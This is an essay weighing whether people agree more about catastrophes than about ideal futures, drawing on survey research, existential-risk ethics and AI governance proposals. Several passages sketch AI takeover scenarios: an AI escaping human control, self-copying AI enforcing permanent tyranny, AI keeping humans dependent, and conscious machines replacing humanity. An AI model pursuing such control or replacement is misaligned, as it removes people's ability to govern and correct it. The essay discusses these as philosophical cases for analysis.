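One line of psychological research seems to point the opposite way from the claim about futures. Koch, Alves and colleagues (2016), in *A General Valence Asymmetry in Similarity*, found that people see good things as more alike than bad things. In a spatial arrangement task, participants moved words around a screen, putting those that seemed similar close together, and they placed good words closer to one another than they placed bad words. The same pattern appeared for words that participants had thought of themselves, words that people disagree about liking, and real-life experiences, as well as in collections of about 14,000 words and 1,000 pictures.

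Alves (2016), in *Manifestations and Consequences of Negative Information's Great Diversity*, explains this by saying that most qualities have one good range with a bad range on either side. Bathwater can be too hot or too cold, and a parent can be too strict or too lax. Alves, Koch and Unkelbach (2017) later argued in *Why good is more alike than bad* that this could explain much of the extra psychological impact of bad news, which other psychologists usually attribute to emotion. The idea fits Hornsey's finding that most people's ideals stop short of the maximum. It also fits some of the fears that Anthropic's users had about AI. Some feared that it would escape human control, while others feared that safety measures would restrict it too much.

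If futures have the same structure, they can go wrong in more ways than they can go right, so fears should be more varied than hopes. This could particularly affect answers to open questions, where ten people might each name a different disaster but all hope for something like peace and prosperity. Anthropic did list more kinds of concern than of hope, but that could also be because it recorded several concerns per person.

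However, how similar futures seem to one person is a separate question from whether people agree about them. Two people can both find good futures more alike than bad ones, yet agree only about the bad ones. Suppose Amina and Boris each arrange six futures on a screen, with similar ones closer together. Both put a plague, a dictatorship and a machine takeover far apart because the three have little in common, but both would do anything to avoid all of them. They put the three good futures close together because everyone in them is healthy, rich and safe. But Amina wants the one in which everybody shares her faith, Boris wants the one in which nobody has any faith, and each would hate to live in the other's.

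We could just as easily imagine two people who agree about the good futures and disagree about the bad ones, so the research on similarity can help predict how many different fears people will mention, but not how many people will reject each one.

A later study complicates even the finding about similarity. In the first of three experiments in *Is good more alike than bad?*, Jablonska, Falkowski and Mackiewicz (2022) showed 42 people five invented politicians. Each politician had scores from −10 to +10 on six qualities, such as honesty and education, and the totals were −48, −24, 0, +24 and +48. Half the participants rated how closely each politician resembled an ideal one, and the other half rated how closely each resembled a bad one.

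Participants judged the +48 candidate to be about one standard deviation closer to the ideal than the +24 candidate. The gap between the −24 and −48 candidates was only about a fifth of a standard deviation, which could easily be due to chance. In all three experiments, participants saw larger differences between good options than between bad ones. Jablonska and colleagues suggest that once something is moderately bad, people stop noticing that it could be worse.

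The first experiment is weak evidence for this. Both bad candidates scored between 0 and 1 out of 10 for resemblance to the ideal, so the worse one could hardly score lower than the other. The other half of the participants compared candidates with a bad politician, and they didn't clearly distinguish the two good candidates either. The two lines of research may also measure different things, since Koch's participants judged whether bad things were different in kind, while Jablonska's judged how bad they were. Someone might give a war and an epidemic the same lowest possible score even though the two have little in common.

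If people stop distinguishing between degrees of badness, surveys will exaggerate their agreement about disasters. Suppose everyone gives 0 out of 10 both to a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and to one that kills everyone. The ratings would show perfect agreement on both, but not whether people think extinction is slightly worse, ten times worse or incomparably worse. People who disagree about that may also disagree about how much to sacrifice to prevent it. This is less of a problem for good futures, because people who see differences between them will spread their ratings out. A survey could therefore find more consensus about bad futures partly because participants hadn't thought about them as carefully.

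### Asking the same people for hopes and fears

Around 1960, Hadley Cantril's interviewers asked the same people about both their hopes and their fears. *The Pattern of Human Concerns* (Cantril, 1965) presents the results, and *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (Easterlin, 1974) explains the method. Interviewers asked each person to imagine their future "in the best possible light" and describe their life, then to do the same for the worst possible light. Finally, they showed a picture of a ladder, with the person's best possible life at the top (10) and the worst at the bottom (0), and asked where the person stood now.

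Because people define the top and bottom of the ladder themselves, two people on the fifth step may want entirely different lives. Their descriptions of their hopes and fears can show whether they agree, but the ladder only measures satisfaction. The two questions were almost symmetrical, and interviewers had to ask "Anything else?" after each. But hopes always came first, and the question about fears began by inviting people to take "the other side of the picture", so some people probably just described the opposite of their hopes.

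Cantril's team sorted the personal hopes into nine categories. The table shows the percentage of people who mentioned each of five categories, in seven of the 12 countries for which Easterlin reprints figures. A dash means the table records no such hopes.

| Country | Economic | Family | Health | Work | International |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominican Republic | 95 | 39 | 17 | 25 | – |
| Nigeria | 90 | 76 | 45 | 19 | – |
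| West Germany | 85 | 27 | 46 | 10 | 15 |
| Egypt | 70 | 53 | 24 | 42 | 2 |
| India | 70 | 39 | 4 | 22 | – |
| United States | 65 | 47 | 48 | 10 | 10 |
| Philippines | 60 | 52 | 6 | 11 | – |

Economic hopes came first in all 12 countries, and either family or health came second. A hope mentioned by an American and one mentioned by a Nigerian have about a 20 per cent chance of belonging to the same category, the same as two hopes mentioned by Americans. The chance is 24 per cent for an Indian and a West German hope, compared with 28 per cent for two Indian hopes and 26 per cent for two West German ones. On this measure, nationality made little difference to what people hoped for in their own lives.

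Easterlin gives no figures for fears by country, but he reports that they too were similar across countries. The main difference from hopes was that health usually mattered more among fears, perhaps because healthy people seldom think to wish for health but can easily imagine losing it. He explains the similarity by saying that most people everywhere spend their time working and raising a family. Different cultures should then share fears about as widely as they share hopes, since a parent who hopes her children will thrive also fears that they won't.

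The categories were broad, however. According to the World Database of Happiness, "economic" hopes included owning a farm, running a business, having modern conveniences and being wealthy. Cantril also sorted the Americans' most common hopes into 18 narrower items, such as housing and a decent standard of living. Using those items, the chance that two American hopes match falls from 20 to about 9 per cent.

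Only 4 per cent of Indians mentioned health, against 48 per cent of Americans, although Indians at the time died much younger on average. They may have mentioned money instead, because they had little of it and needed it for food and medicine.

The claim about futures usually concerns whole societies, and at that level Cantril's categories hide sharper disagreements. He also asked people about their hopes and fears for their country, and the World Database of Happiness lists what each category included. "Political" hopes included honest government, freedom, national unity and a socialist government. "Political" fears included dishonest government, communism and the country becoming socialist. A Cuban who hoped for socialism and an American who feared it would both count as having political concerns, and a researcher who looked only at the totals might think they agreed. The social category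 of national fears, which covers discrimination and poor schools, also includes one fear about technology, "too much mechanization and standardization".

The threat of nuclear war barely appears among the personal hopes. Nine per cent of Americans mentioned peace, and the table lists no international hopes in five of the 12 countries. The Harvard Crimson's *Not Many Worry About War, Says Stouffer in 'Look'* reports a similar figure from a few years earlier, when 8 per cent of 6,500 Americans surveyed by the sociologist Samuel Stouffer were most worried about war and other world problems. The questions differed, but most people evidently gave little thought to peace as a hope or war as a worry. Direct questions did reveal a dread of nuclear war in the United States. If Cantril's interviewers had also asked people to rate a few disasters, they might have learned whether people in Lagos and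 Manila shared that dread or whether it was mostly an American fear.

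## The argument that avoiding catastrophe is common ground

Surveys haven't shown that people agree more about what they fear from AI than about what they hope for. But people could have good reasons to prevent the same disasters even if they don't mention them to an interviewer. Some writers argue that extinction would end whatever a person values. Others argue that every culture recognises certain great evils, or that people can accept the same rule for different reasons.

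### Whatever people value, extinction ends it

Leech (2018), in *Existential risk as common cause*, begins with someone who thinks that only art makes life worth living. She could spend her life in galleries or raise money for artists, but nobody can enjoy art if everyone is dead. The same reasoning applies to other values, and Leech borrows a list of well over a hundred, from adventure and beauty to obedience, envy and racism. Spelled out in full, the argument is:

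1. A person values something for its own sake.
2. Extinction would end that thing and prevent any more of it.
3. So she has a reason to prevent extinction.
4. Extinction is likely enough, and preventable enough, that working against it does more for what she values than promoting it directly.
5. So preventing extinction should be her priority.

Nearly everyone except nihilists accepts the first premise. The second is true of art and friendship but doubtful for some other values on the list. Peace, for example, would continue on a planet without people. A believer whose highest good is life with God after death needn't think that extinction would end that life, though extinction would stop anyone else from being born to enjoy it. AI further weakens the second premise, because machines that had killed everyone might go on proving theorems. Someone who values knowledge wherever it exists would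 then lose less than someone who values human company.

The fourth premise depends on how much people care about distant generations. Suppose humanity would otherwise last $N$ centuries, each with the same amount of art. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by $d$ protects $dN$ centuries' worth of art on average, so it beats a project that raises this century's art by a share $g$ if

$$dN > g$$

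If humanity would last a million years, $N$ is 10,000, and lowering the risk by one in a million is worth 1 per cent of a century's art. For someone who cares only about the present century, $N$ is 1 and the same project is worth 10,000 times less. Leech accepts that the argument is for people who judge actions by their consequences and give future lives reasonable weight. He originally exempted anyone almost certain that extinction won't happen, but dropped the exemption after reading the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that a low risk implies a longer future, and so more to protect.

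An international agreement doesn't need the fifth step. Citizens can support limits on dangerous AI as long as they have some reason to prevent extinction, even if preventing it isn't their priority. But we can't infer from this how much they would give up to prevent it.

### Who can ignore the argument

Leech lists the kinds of people who can ignore his argument but has almost no evidence on how common they are. Complete egoists are probably rare, and he notes that the philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks even they should care about avoiding catastrophe. Scheffler asks us to imagine that everyone else will die 30 days after we do. Much of what we do now, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would then seem pointless.

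People who put their own family or community first are far more common. In Confucian ethics, people owe more to their parents than to strangers, and most parents in any culture do more for their own children. But extinction would kill their families too. If the risk of extinction over the next 80 years is 1 per cent, a child's chance of dying that way is about the same as an American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident, which is reason enough for people who put their families first to want a government to deal with the risk.

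Such people can still choose to help their neighbours rather than give money to prevent extinction. One commenter on Leech's essay cited an estimate that reducing extinction risk costs $100,000 for each living person saved, compared with $3,500 for a malaria charity. Another cited $3 to $1,000 for work on AI. With estimates this far apart, people who care only about those alive now can't tell whether reducing extinction risk or fighting malaria is the better use of their money.

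Another exemption covers people who *honour* values instead of *promoting* them, a distinction Leech takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Someone who honours honesty doesn't lie, even if one lie would prevent ten others. Many religious commandments work this way, as does Kantian ethics. People who think like this may feel no duty to reduce the risk from asteroids, but a rule against killing also forbids building a machine that is likely to kill everyone. When people create the danger themselves, honouring can support a firmer prohibition than promoting does, because a promoter might accept a small risk of extinction in return for a large enough benefit.

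Some people think that life is bad on balance. This view is probably uncommon even in societies influenced by Buddhism and similar traditions. In Hornsey and colleagues' study, people in those societies typically wanted to live to 100, which few would choose if they thought life was bad. Buddhism does teach that ordinary existence involves suffering, and it aims at release from rebirth. But Buddhist ethics also forbids killing, and in the traditional view most people who die are reborn, so killing everyone wouldn't release them.

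The argument is harder to make to people who believe that humans do more harm than good to nature. Leech first argued that they should still oppose man-made risks, because these could end all life. A commenter replied that no engineered disease would kill every species and that some small organisms would survive a nuclear winter. Leech agreed, and said he had been thinking of AI and nanotechnology. Another commenter argued instead that without humans to shade the Earth, the brightening sun will kill most plants and animals within a billion years.

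### Trusting God with the far future

A Christian commenter suggested that looking after the distant future might be God's job. In Leech's summary, the Bible tells people not to worry, God is better at long-term planning than humans, and God promised after the Flood not to destroy the world that way again. Leech replied that if God acts through the whole course of history, human precautions are part of how God protects the world, so believers still have to take them. The commenter answered that God might act in addition to humans, which would give a Christian somewhat less reason to worry than an atheist.

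A believer with somewhat less reason to take precautions still has a reason to take them. If she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that God would prevent an extinction that humans had failed to prevent, her precautions are worth a tenth as much as they would otherwise be. Only near-certainty would make them pointless, and most believers don't rely on God alone to protect them from nearer dangers. A saying attributed to Muhammad, for example, advises a man to tie up his camel and then trust in God.

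Someone who expects the Last Judgement soon is less likely to be persuaded, because she may see no point in protecting the next million years. She could still object to a company that risks ending the world before then. Secular trust that others will prevent a catastrophe may be more common than these religious views. Another commenter thought that many people assume someone else is handling the problem and prefer to focus on their families and communities. They can share every value of the people who worry about extinction but disagree about whether they themselves need to act.

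### The same argument in favour of extinction

A commenter objected that Leech's argument also works in reverse: suffering, cruelty and injustice are bad in themselves, and extinction would end them and prevent any more, so there is a reason to *want* extinction. The commenter also thought that people agree more about such evils than about goods.

The discussion ended with the reply that most people don't oppose having children, so they presumably think the good in life outweighs the bad. This is a fair answer, but it means agreeing on what is bad isn't enough. People who agree only that suffering is bad have no reason to save humanity. They also need to think that something in human life is worth keeping, though they don't have to agree on what.

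### Great evils that every culture recognises

In his 1948 essay *Utopia and Violence*, the philosopher Karl Popper advises reformers to fight concrete evils instead of working towards an ideal society. The state should guarantee a minimum income and build hospitals, for example, and leave people to pursue happiness privately. Popper thought it fairly easy to agree on the worst evils, because people either suffer from poverty, war and disease themselves or meet others who do. But people know ideals only from dreams, he argued, so they have no shared experience to appeal to when they disagree. He feared that utopians would therefore end up crushing their rivals.

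Popper's reason for expecting agreement applies much better to unemployment than to extinction, which nobody has experienced. Anyone who argues about extinction has to rely on imagination, just as a utopian does. Popper also wanted reformers to change one institution at a time and learn from their mistakes, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, but nobody can learn from extinction. He could reply that people can reason about disasters in advance, and the essay warns that new weapons might destroy civilisation, perhaps within a decade. But by 1948 people had seen what atomic bombs did to two cities, and no AI system has done anything comparable.

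Critics also object to Popper's claim, quoted in *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, that there is "no symmetry between suffering and happiness". In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that if reducing suffering were all that mattered, a ruler who could painlessly kill everyone ought to do so. His defenders can answer that Popper was setting priorities for public policy, and that his opposition to violence would rule out the killing. This answer is convincing, but it relies on a separate principle against killing.

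Judith Shklar, a political theorist whose Jewish family fled Latvia, also began with the worst evil instead of the highest good. In *The Liberalism of Fear* (1989), she traced this approach to early defenders of religious toleration, who were horrified by cruelty. She described the worst evil as "cruelty and the fear it inspires, and the very fear of fear itself" (quoted in Kaufmann, *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar*). In *Putting Public Cruelty First*, Invernizzi (2026) reads her as mainly concerned with what the powerful do to the weak. A police state run with AI would be a clear example of this cruelty, but a machine that killed everyone by accident would not be cruel, even though the result would be a disaster.

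Some critics find Shklar complacent because a society can avoid the worst without being just. Hall's *Complacent and Conservative?* defends her against this charge. One good reply is that freeing weak people from fear of officials, soldiers and employers would require large changes almost everywhere.

In *Ordinary Vices* (1984), Shklar herself raised an objection that is more serious for comparing cultures. People who think the worst sins are offences against God don't put cruelty first. They can still support a ban on cruelty, because they only need to condemn it, not rank it above blasphemy. But the ranking matters if a government wants to use AI to find and punish blasphemers.

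When people said that other cultures accept cruelty, Shklar replied that we should ask those most likely to suffer it, in conditions where they can answer freely. By that standard, a survey of educated city residents on a commercial web panel is poor evidence of what a culture accepts.

The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire, who interrogated Nazi officials as an intelligence officer, listed several great evils in *Innocence and Experience* (1989), including murder, enslavement, starvation, torture and friendlessness. He thought that people in every age had recognised these evils, but that their ideas of a good life would always differ.

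One objection is that many societies practised slavery for centuries. Hampshire could reply that even slaveholders wanted to avoid being enslaved themselves, and that defenders of slavery had to explain why it was acceptable for others. Aristotle, for example, argued that some people were slaves by nature. On this view, people agree that the great evils need a justification but may disagree about when they are justified. Two governments could both dread mass death and still build dangerous AI, each saying that the other left it no choice. Hampshire thought people should settle such conflicts through fair procedures that give each side a hearing, since they won't come to share the same ideals.

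Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, wrote about technologies that could do irreversible harm to the whole world. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he advised giving prophecies of doom more weight than prophecies of bliss. Like Popper, he thought that people recognise evil more easily than good. But he saw that distant disasters don't automatically frighten people, so he thought we have a duty to imagine them and let ourselves be moved. If he was right, surveys may find little shared fear of extinction because most people haven't yet tried to picture it.

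Both sides can make prophecies of doom, though. One expert may predict that advanced AI will kill everyone, and another that a plague will kill everyone without it. Jonas thought that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence to make life better, but that a great gamble might be justified to avert a supreme evil. This rules out risking extinction to get rich, but it doesn't settle the choice between the AI and the plague. To make that choice, people have to compare probabilities, as they would under Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

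### One rule, different reasons

People with different moral outlooks may still be able to agree on a rule, each for their own reasons. Rawls called this an *overlapping consensus* and contrasted it with a truce, which each side keeps only until it is strong enough to win. A Muslim, a Catholic and an atheist who all think torture is wrong should still oppose it when their own side is in power.

Sunstein's *incompletely theorised agreement* requires less, because people only have to agree on what to do in a particular case and can leave the underlying principles unsettled. City councillors might all vote to keep facial recognition out of schools, for example, even though one cares about privacy, another about cost, and a third dislikes it without knowing why. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends such agreements when a theoretical dispute looks unlikely to end soon and a practical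 problem is urgent, and gives the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example.

ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, apply both ideas to relations between East Asia and the West. They argue that misunderstanding causes more of the mistrust than people suppose. For instance, Westerners often assume that China cares little about data privacy, but its government banned 100 apps in November 2019 for failing to meet privacy standards. Where real disagreements remain, the researchers think countries can still agree on practical rules. They cite the philosopher Charles Taylor's point that Buddhists and Western liberals can support the same human rights despite very different views of the individual.

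Wong, a critic whom ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues discuss, fears that rules acceptable to everyone will be too "thin" to have any moral content. They reply that a rule with several independent justifications is more robust because it can survive if one justification fails. This is plausible as long as everyone understands the rule the same way. If one country supports "human control of AI" to protect individual freedom and another supports it to protect state authority, they will disagree when an official orders an AI to monitor a journalist.

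Stix and Maas describe a different divide, between experts who worry about present harms from AI, such as discrimination, and those who worry about more advanced systems. Both groups might want limits on AI-made disinformation, the first because it harms people now and the second because a misinformed society will handle later dangers badly. But the agreement may break down when circumstances change, since nobody has established how far it extends. Acting on it quickly may also cut short a debate that would have led both groups to a better policy.

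Stix and Maas also warn that groups may agree only on vague aims, such as responsible AI development, which commit nobody to anything. An agreement to certify products with particular safety tests is much more useful. Vagueness is a serious problem for any claimed consensus on avoiding catastrophe, because "AI must not cause a catastrophe" is as vague as "AI must be responsible" until people say which systems they would stop.

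### Building AI safety on negative human rights

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, try to make such an agreement specific. A *negative* right protects people from interference, as the rights to life and property do. A *positive* right entitles them to something, such as education or a pension. The proposal is that AI systems should pursue their goals only in ways that respect negative rights:

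1. Governments agree on an international convention that lists the protected rights.
2. A court or similar body decides whether particular behaviour violates them.
3. AI systems learn to predict those decisions from past cases and other sources.
4. Before acting, a system discards any plan that it predicts would be a violation.

The proposal builds on work by the philosopher Iason Gabriel. In 2020 he distinguished between a minimalist aim for AI, to avoid unsafe outcomes, and a maximalist one, to produce as much value as possible. He considered human rights one possible basis for a consensus that people from different traditions could support. But he thought it might be premature to speak of a consensus about AI, partly because most published principles came from companies and richer countries.

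Bajgar and Horenovsky expect more agreement on negative rights than on human values in general. People's values differ widely within and between countries, and are hard even to define. By contrast, practically every country already protects life, physical safety and property to some extent, and has courts to interpret those protections. Negative rights also seem less controversial internationally than economic and social rights. Although governments disagree about which rights citizens should have against the state, Bajgar and Horenovsky argue that even authoritarian governments don't want dangerous machines violating rights in their streets.

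They also cite a review of 84 lists of AI principles, in which 60 included avoiding harm and 47 included privacy. The writers of the other 24 may have thought avoiding harm too obvious to mention. But principles this general are easy to endorse. Bajgar and Horenovsky themselves quote a political theorist's warning that people drafting charters use abstract language to get agreement, which leaves the disagreements for later. They propose letting a court settle what a right means in each case. Governments would then have to agree on the court, which may be harder than agreeing on the right to life.

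The proposal may also be too lenient about small chances of enormous harm. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest that an AI treat a rights violation as a very large but finite penalty, weighted by its probability, so that rights don't paralyse an AI that can't be certain of anything. If the penalty is $1 billion and the chance of a violation is 1 per cent, the expected cost is $10 million, so the AI would go ahead with a plan that earns $20 million. That could be reasonable for damage to property, but it isn't when everyone could die, so the convention would need to limit the risk itself in such cases.

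The expected agreement is also mostly about machines that act on their own. A government that doesn't want an AI to decide by itself to imprison people may still want one that helps the police find dissidents. Bajgar and Horenovsky limit their proposal to civilian uses and leave military and security systems for later work, although governments are most likely to demand exceptions for those systems.

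## Whether avoidance can do without positive goals

People who propose avoiding catastrophe as common ground hope this won't require agreement on what a good future is. But people may need some idea of a good future to say which bad ones count as catastrophes, to decide how much risk is worth taking, and to tell a powerful AI what to do.

### A potential that nobody has defined

Existential catastrophe includes extinction, which is easy to define because it means that no humans are left. Bostrom, whose papers made the term standard, also includes the "permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's potential for "desirable future development". This part is harder to define because whether a development is desirable depends on who is judging it.

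Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that defining existential catastrophe as the loss of a good future ties its study to one group's values. For Bostrom, a good future includes technological maturity, meaning the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature, and never reaching it is also an existential catastrophe. A billion years of sustainable and equal life without much new technology would then be in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp suspect that few people would agree, though they admit that researchers have hardly surveyed the public on such questions. They first published the argument in 2021, when both worked at university centres that study existential risks, so they were criticising their own field.

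If humanity can't reach technological maturity without superhuman AI, then a treaty never to build it would itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. One country could therefore sign the treaty to prevent an existential catastrophe while another believes the treaty would cause one.

Toby Ord tries to avoid the problem in his book *The Precipice* by leaving humanity's "potential" open. Cremer and Kemp reply that his account still depends on his own values. For example, he counts a permanent return to life without farming as a catastrophe, but doesn't explain why someone who cares mainly about virtue, freedom or equality should agree. They also find the definition too vague to use, since it doesn't specify how much potential has to be lost.

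People can recognise some losses without agreeing on an ideal future. Cremer and Kemp largely accept this. They think that almost nobody would want to live through a nuclear winter, and that most people would probably agree on avoiding extinction.

But the answer only covers outcomes that destroy nearly everything anyone values. If each value system has its own list of catastrophes, the list of those they all share can only get shorter as more value systems are added. Cremer and Kemp therefore want researchers to study the risk of extinction separately from which societies are good. To study which societies are good, they suggest starting with dystopias that most value systems would reject.

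### Four possible catastrophes

How short the shared list is becomes clearer with examples. Consider four futures:

1. **Extinction:** an AI kills everyone, and nothing conscious takes our place.
2. **World tyranny:** one regime uses AI to rule the whole world for good.
3. **Comfortable dependence:** people live long, healthy and entertaining lives, but AI makes every important decision and no human could take over.
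4. **AI successors:** humans die out, and conscious machines happier than we are replace them.

The table gives the author's judgement of whether each future would be a catastrophe for someone who put a single value first, though real people hold several of these values at once.

| What she values most | Extinction | World tyranny | Comfortable dependence | AI successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her family and people | Yes | Not if they are safe | No | Yes |
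| Self-government | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not, if the machines govern themselves |
| Obedience to God | Usually | Not if the regime enforces her faith | Only if people abandon God | Usually |
| Total happiness | Yes, if future lives would be happy | Depends on how happy people are | Only if far more happiness was possible | No |
| Absence of suffering | Not if it is painless | Usually | No | No |

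People judge extinction more consistently than any other outcome, but they object to it for different reasons. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births. She and someone who wants as many happy lives as possible would both oppose a machine that kills everyone, but they would disagree about whether extinction would be wrong if everyone freely decided not to have children.

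In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, the philosopher William MacAskill claims that Americans would together pay over $1 trillion (about $3,000 each) to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone. The figure presumably extrapolates from what people pay to avoid ordinary dangers, and Americans haven't actually been asked to pay it. Still, it suggests that the wish to survive is strong even in people who never mention extinction to an interviewer.

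Forethought, a research organisation that MacAskill works with, counts a permanent world tyranny as an existential catastrophe in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), even if nobody dies. Tyrannies have so far ended, partly because tyrants die. But Forethought points out that an AI could copy itself, store the copies in many places and check its goals against the originals, so it might enforce the same constitution indefinitely.

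Most people would be horrified if their enemies ruled like this, but some might welcome a world government that enforced their own faith, and others might accept a world government out of fear. Bostrom has argued that some future technologies could be so dangerous that preventing their misuse would require surveilling everyone. Cremer and Kemp write that some may find this solution appealing and others appalling. People could still agree that nobody should be able to seize permanent power, because each side fears that the other would get it. But this is closer to what Rawls called a truce than to an overlapping consensus.

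Comfortable dependence is a harder case. Forethought describes something similar, in which an AI takes control and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps humans alive as we have kept giant pandas. That is plainly a catastrophe if the AI wastes everything else, but if the humans are happy and the rest of the future goes well, someone who mainly wants health and a secure family has little to complain about. Forethought's sketch of a "common-sense utopia" includes happiness, peace, restored nature and freedom to do almost anything harmless. It doesn't specify whether humans or machines govern, which an advocate of self-government would ask first.

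About a fifth of the people in Anthropic's interviews worried about human autonomy, so the objection to dependence is fairly common. We don't know how many of them would still object if dependence came with a cure for every disease. A ban on dependence would also be hard to write, because people might let AI choose their medicines, then their schools' budgets, then their laws, and each step could seem helpful.

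People disagree most sharply about AI successors, because some would consider them a success. Bostrom's definition covers "Earth-originating intelligent life", which can include machines, and he has suggested that permanently preventing humans from changing their biological nature might be an existential catastrophe. In the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, one reader argued that a world full of happy digital beings would be flourishing even if they disempowered humans. The same reader cited a conversation in which the economist Tyler Cowen imagined aliens who might do away with us but would be happier on Earth than we are. Cowen said he knew of no utilitarian who would fight on the aliens' side, and the philosopher Peter Singer replied that Cowen had just met one. Another reader called this open support for genocide, at least in theory.

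Singer and his critic could both sign a treaty to protect "the future of intelligent life" and mean opposite things by it. They could more easily agree to forbid AI that kills people against their will, since the war in which Singer chose a side was hypothetical. But humans could also be replaced without any killing. MacAskill expects that digital beings in our solar system could outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one, so if they could vote, humans would lose every election. People on the other side of the dispute would see denying them votes as a catastrophe.

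### Whether survival is enough

Even if people agreed on a list of catastrophes, they would still have to decide how much avoiding them matters compared with everything else. Bostrom's maxipok rule is that, when we act for the good of everyone, we should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. If the rule is right, people can mostly ignore their disagreements about ideals, because improving the future in other ways matters much less than avoiding existential catastrophe.

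Forethought rejects the rule. Its argument starts from the fact that anything we do can improve the long-run future in two ways, by making catastrophe less likely or by making the future better if no catastrophe happens. Let $P$ be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and $K$ the average value of the future if we do, and count catastrophe as zero. If an action changes these from $P_0$ and $K_0$ to $P_1$ and $K_1$, the expected gain is

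$$(P_1 - P_0)K_0 + P_1(K_1 - K_0)$$

The first term is the gain from lower risk, and the second is the gain from a better future. Maxipok works as a guide only if the second term is always small.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) gives an example in which avoiding catastrophe isn't enough. Humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century without a catastrophe, but the future after that will probably be only 10 per cent as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. MacAskill says these numbers are close to his own views. The last two rows extend his example.

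| | Chance of survival | Value if we survive | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Remove all the risk | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Raise the value slightly | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Raise it a little more | 80% | 15% | 12% |
| Raise it more but accept more risk | 75% | 15% | 11.25% |

Raising the value of surviving futures from 10 to 15 per cent gains twice as much as removing every existential risk, and is still the better choice even if it makes catastrophe somewhat more likely. But this result depends on the assumed chance of survival and value of the future. If humanity had only a 20 per cent chance of survival and a surviving future would be half as good as possible, removing the risk would gain 40 points, compared with 10 for making surviving futures perfect. MacAskill accepts that his argument fails for people who think doom is very likely. He thinks its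 main weakness is that nobody knows how to improve the far future reliably, so he claims only that improving it is about as important as ensuring survival.

Following maxipok could even do harm. Forethought imagines that terrorists could soon make a disease that kills everyone, and that a strong world government would reduce this century's risk of extinction from 1 per cent to nothing. The same government would make all future societies 5 per cent worse by reducing diversity and controlling citizens more tightly. Following maxipok would still mean choosing the government, even though the expected value would be 95 per cent of what it would be if the danger didn't exist, compared with 99 per cent without the government.

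The example shows how people who dread the same catastrophe can still disagree about preventing it. Someone who thinks the government would make the future only half a per cent worse should support it, and so should someone who thinks the extra order would be an improvement. They all agree about extinction and the probabilities, but they disagree about what a good society is like.

The disagreement can also lead one side to take much larger risks. For example, a Futurist and a Modern Green, who favour two of the four ideal societies, might both expect an 80 per cent chance of survival on the present course. The Green values the future it leads to at 60 per cent of her ideal, and the Futurist at 10 per cent of his. A reckless AI project would cut the chance of survival to 60 per cent, but if it worked, the Futurist would value the result at 50 per cent of his ideal and the Green at 10 per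 cent of hers. The expected value would rise from 8 to 30 per cent for him and fall from 48 to 6 per cent for her. Few people make decisions by multiplying like this, but anyone who finds the present course nearly worthless has less to lose from a gamble.

### When survival might nearly be enough

Bostrom's defence is that likely futures may fall into two groups, very good ones and very bad ones. Moving from the bad group to the good one would then matter much more than improving a future within its group. He has suggested that many decent civilisations would get closer to the best one over time. Forethought compares this to a planet's gravity, which captures anything that comes near enough.

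Forethought doubts that people would reliably converge like this. An immortal dictator might learn what is right and not care, or avoid learning it so as not to change his mind. Different groups might also divide up space and use their shares well or badly, in which case the future as a whole could have almost any value in between.

A second defence is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be. Forethought admits that this is intuitive, since few people would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. If the limit is low enough, almost any decent future comes close to it, and survival is most of what matters. Forethought objects that there seems to be no similar limit to how *bad* a future can be. In that case, a tiny chance of a vast hell could outweigh all the good that survival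 might bring. Promoting extinction might then be best, which is the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

What people want may matter more for finding common ground than whether value has a limit. Hornsey and colleagues typically found moderate ideals, and people who hold them may be satisfied with many different futures. Maxipok would then be a fairly good guide to what those people want, but a poor one for someone who thinks anything short of filling the galaxy with joy is a terrible waste. Avoidance may therefore be better common ground among ordinary people than among those who think most about the far future.

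### Safety first, ideals later

Even someone with grand ambitions might put survival first because it keeps later choices open. People who survive can change a bad constitution or discover that their ideals were mistaken, but nobody can correct extinction. Ord builds on this idea by proposing that humanity first reach "existential security", where existential risks are very low, and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what its potential is. A Muslim, a socialist and a transhumanist could all support the first stage and still hope to win the argument in the second.

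Cremer and Kemp object that the stages are in the wrong order. People can't know that they have reached existential security until they know what counts as an existential catastrophe, but Ord leaves much of that to the Long Reflection. If a stable theocracy is a catastrophe, for instance, humanity has to prevent it before the Long Reflection starts. Reaching safety will also mean choosing between values. Even the COVID-19 pandemic, a far smaller crisis, produced bitter disputes over freedom and health. Cremer and Kemp also ask who Ord means by "we" when he writes that "we" will have time to think.

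Postponing the choice isn't neutral either. A patient who needs a drug that only advanced AI can discover may die during the Long Reflection. Someone who believes God has already revealed how to live may see no point in centuries of discussion and fear that it will weaken people's faith.

MacAskill adds that a world which narrowly escapes extinction is probably badly coordinated or badly led. If countries survive an AI arms race by luck, the winners may not include everyone else in a patient discussion. So survival alone doesn't guarantee that choices stay open.

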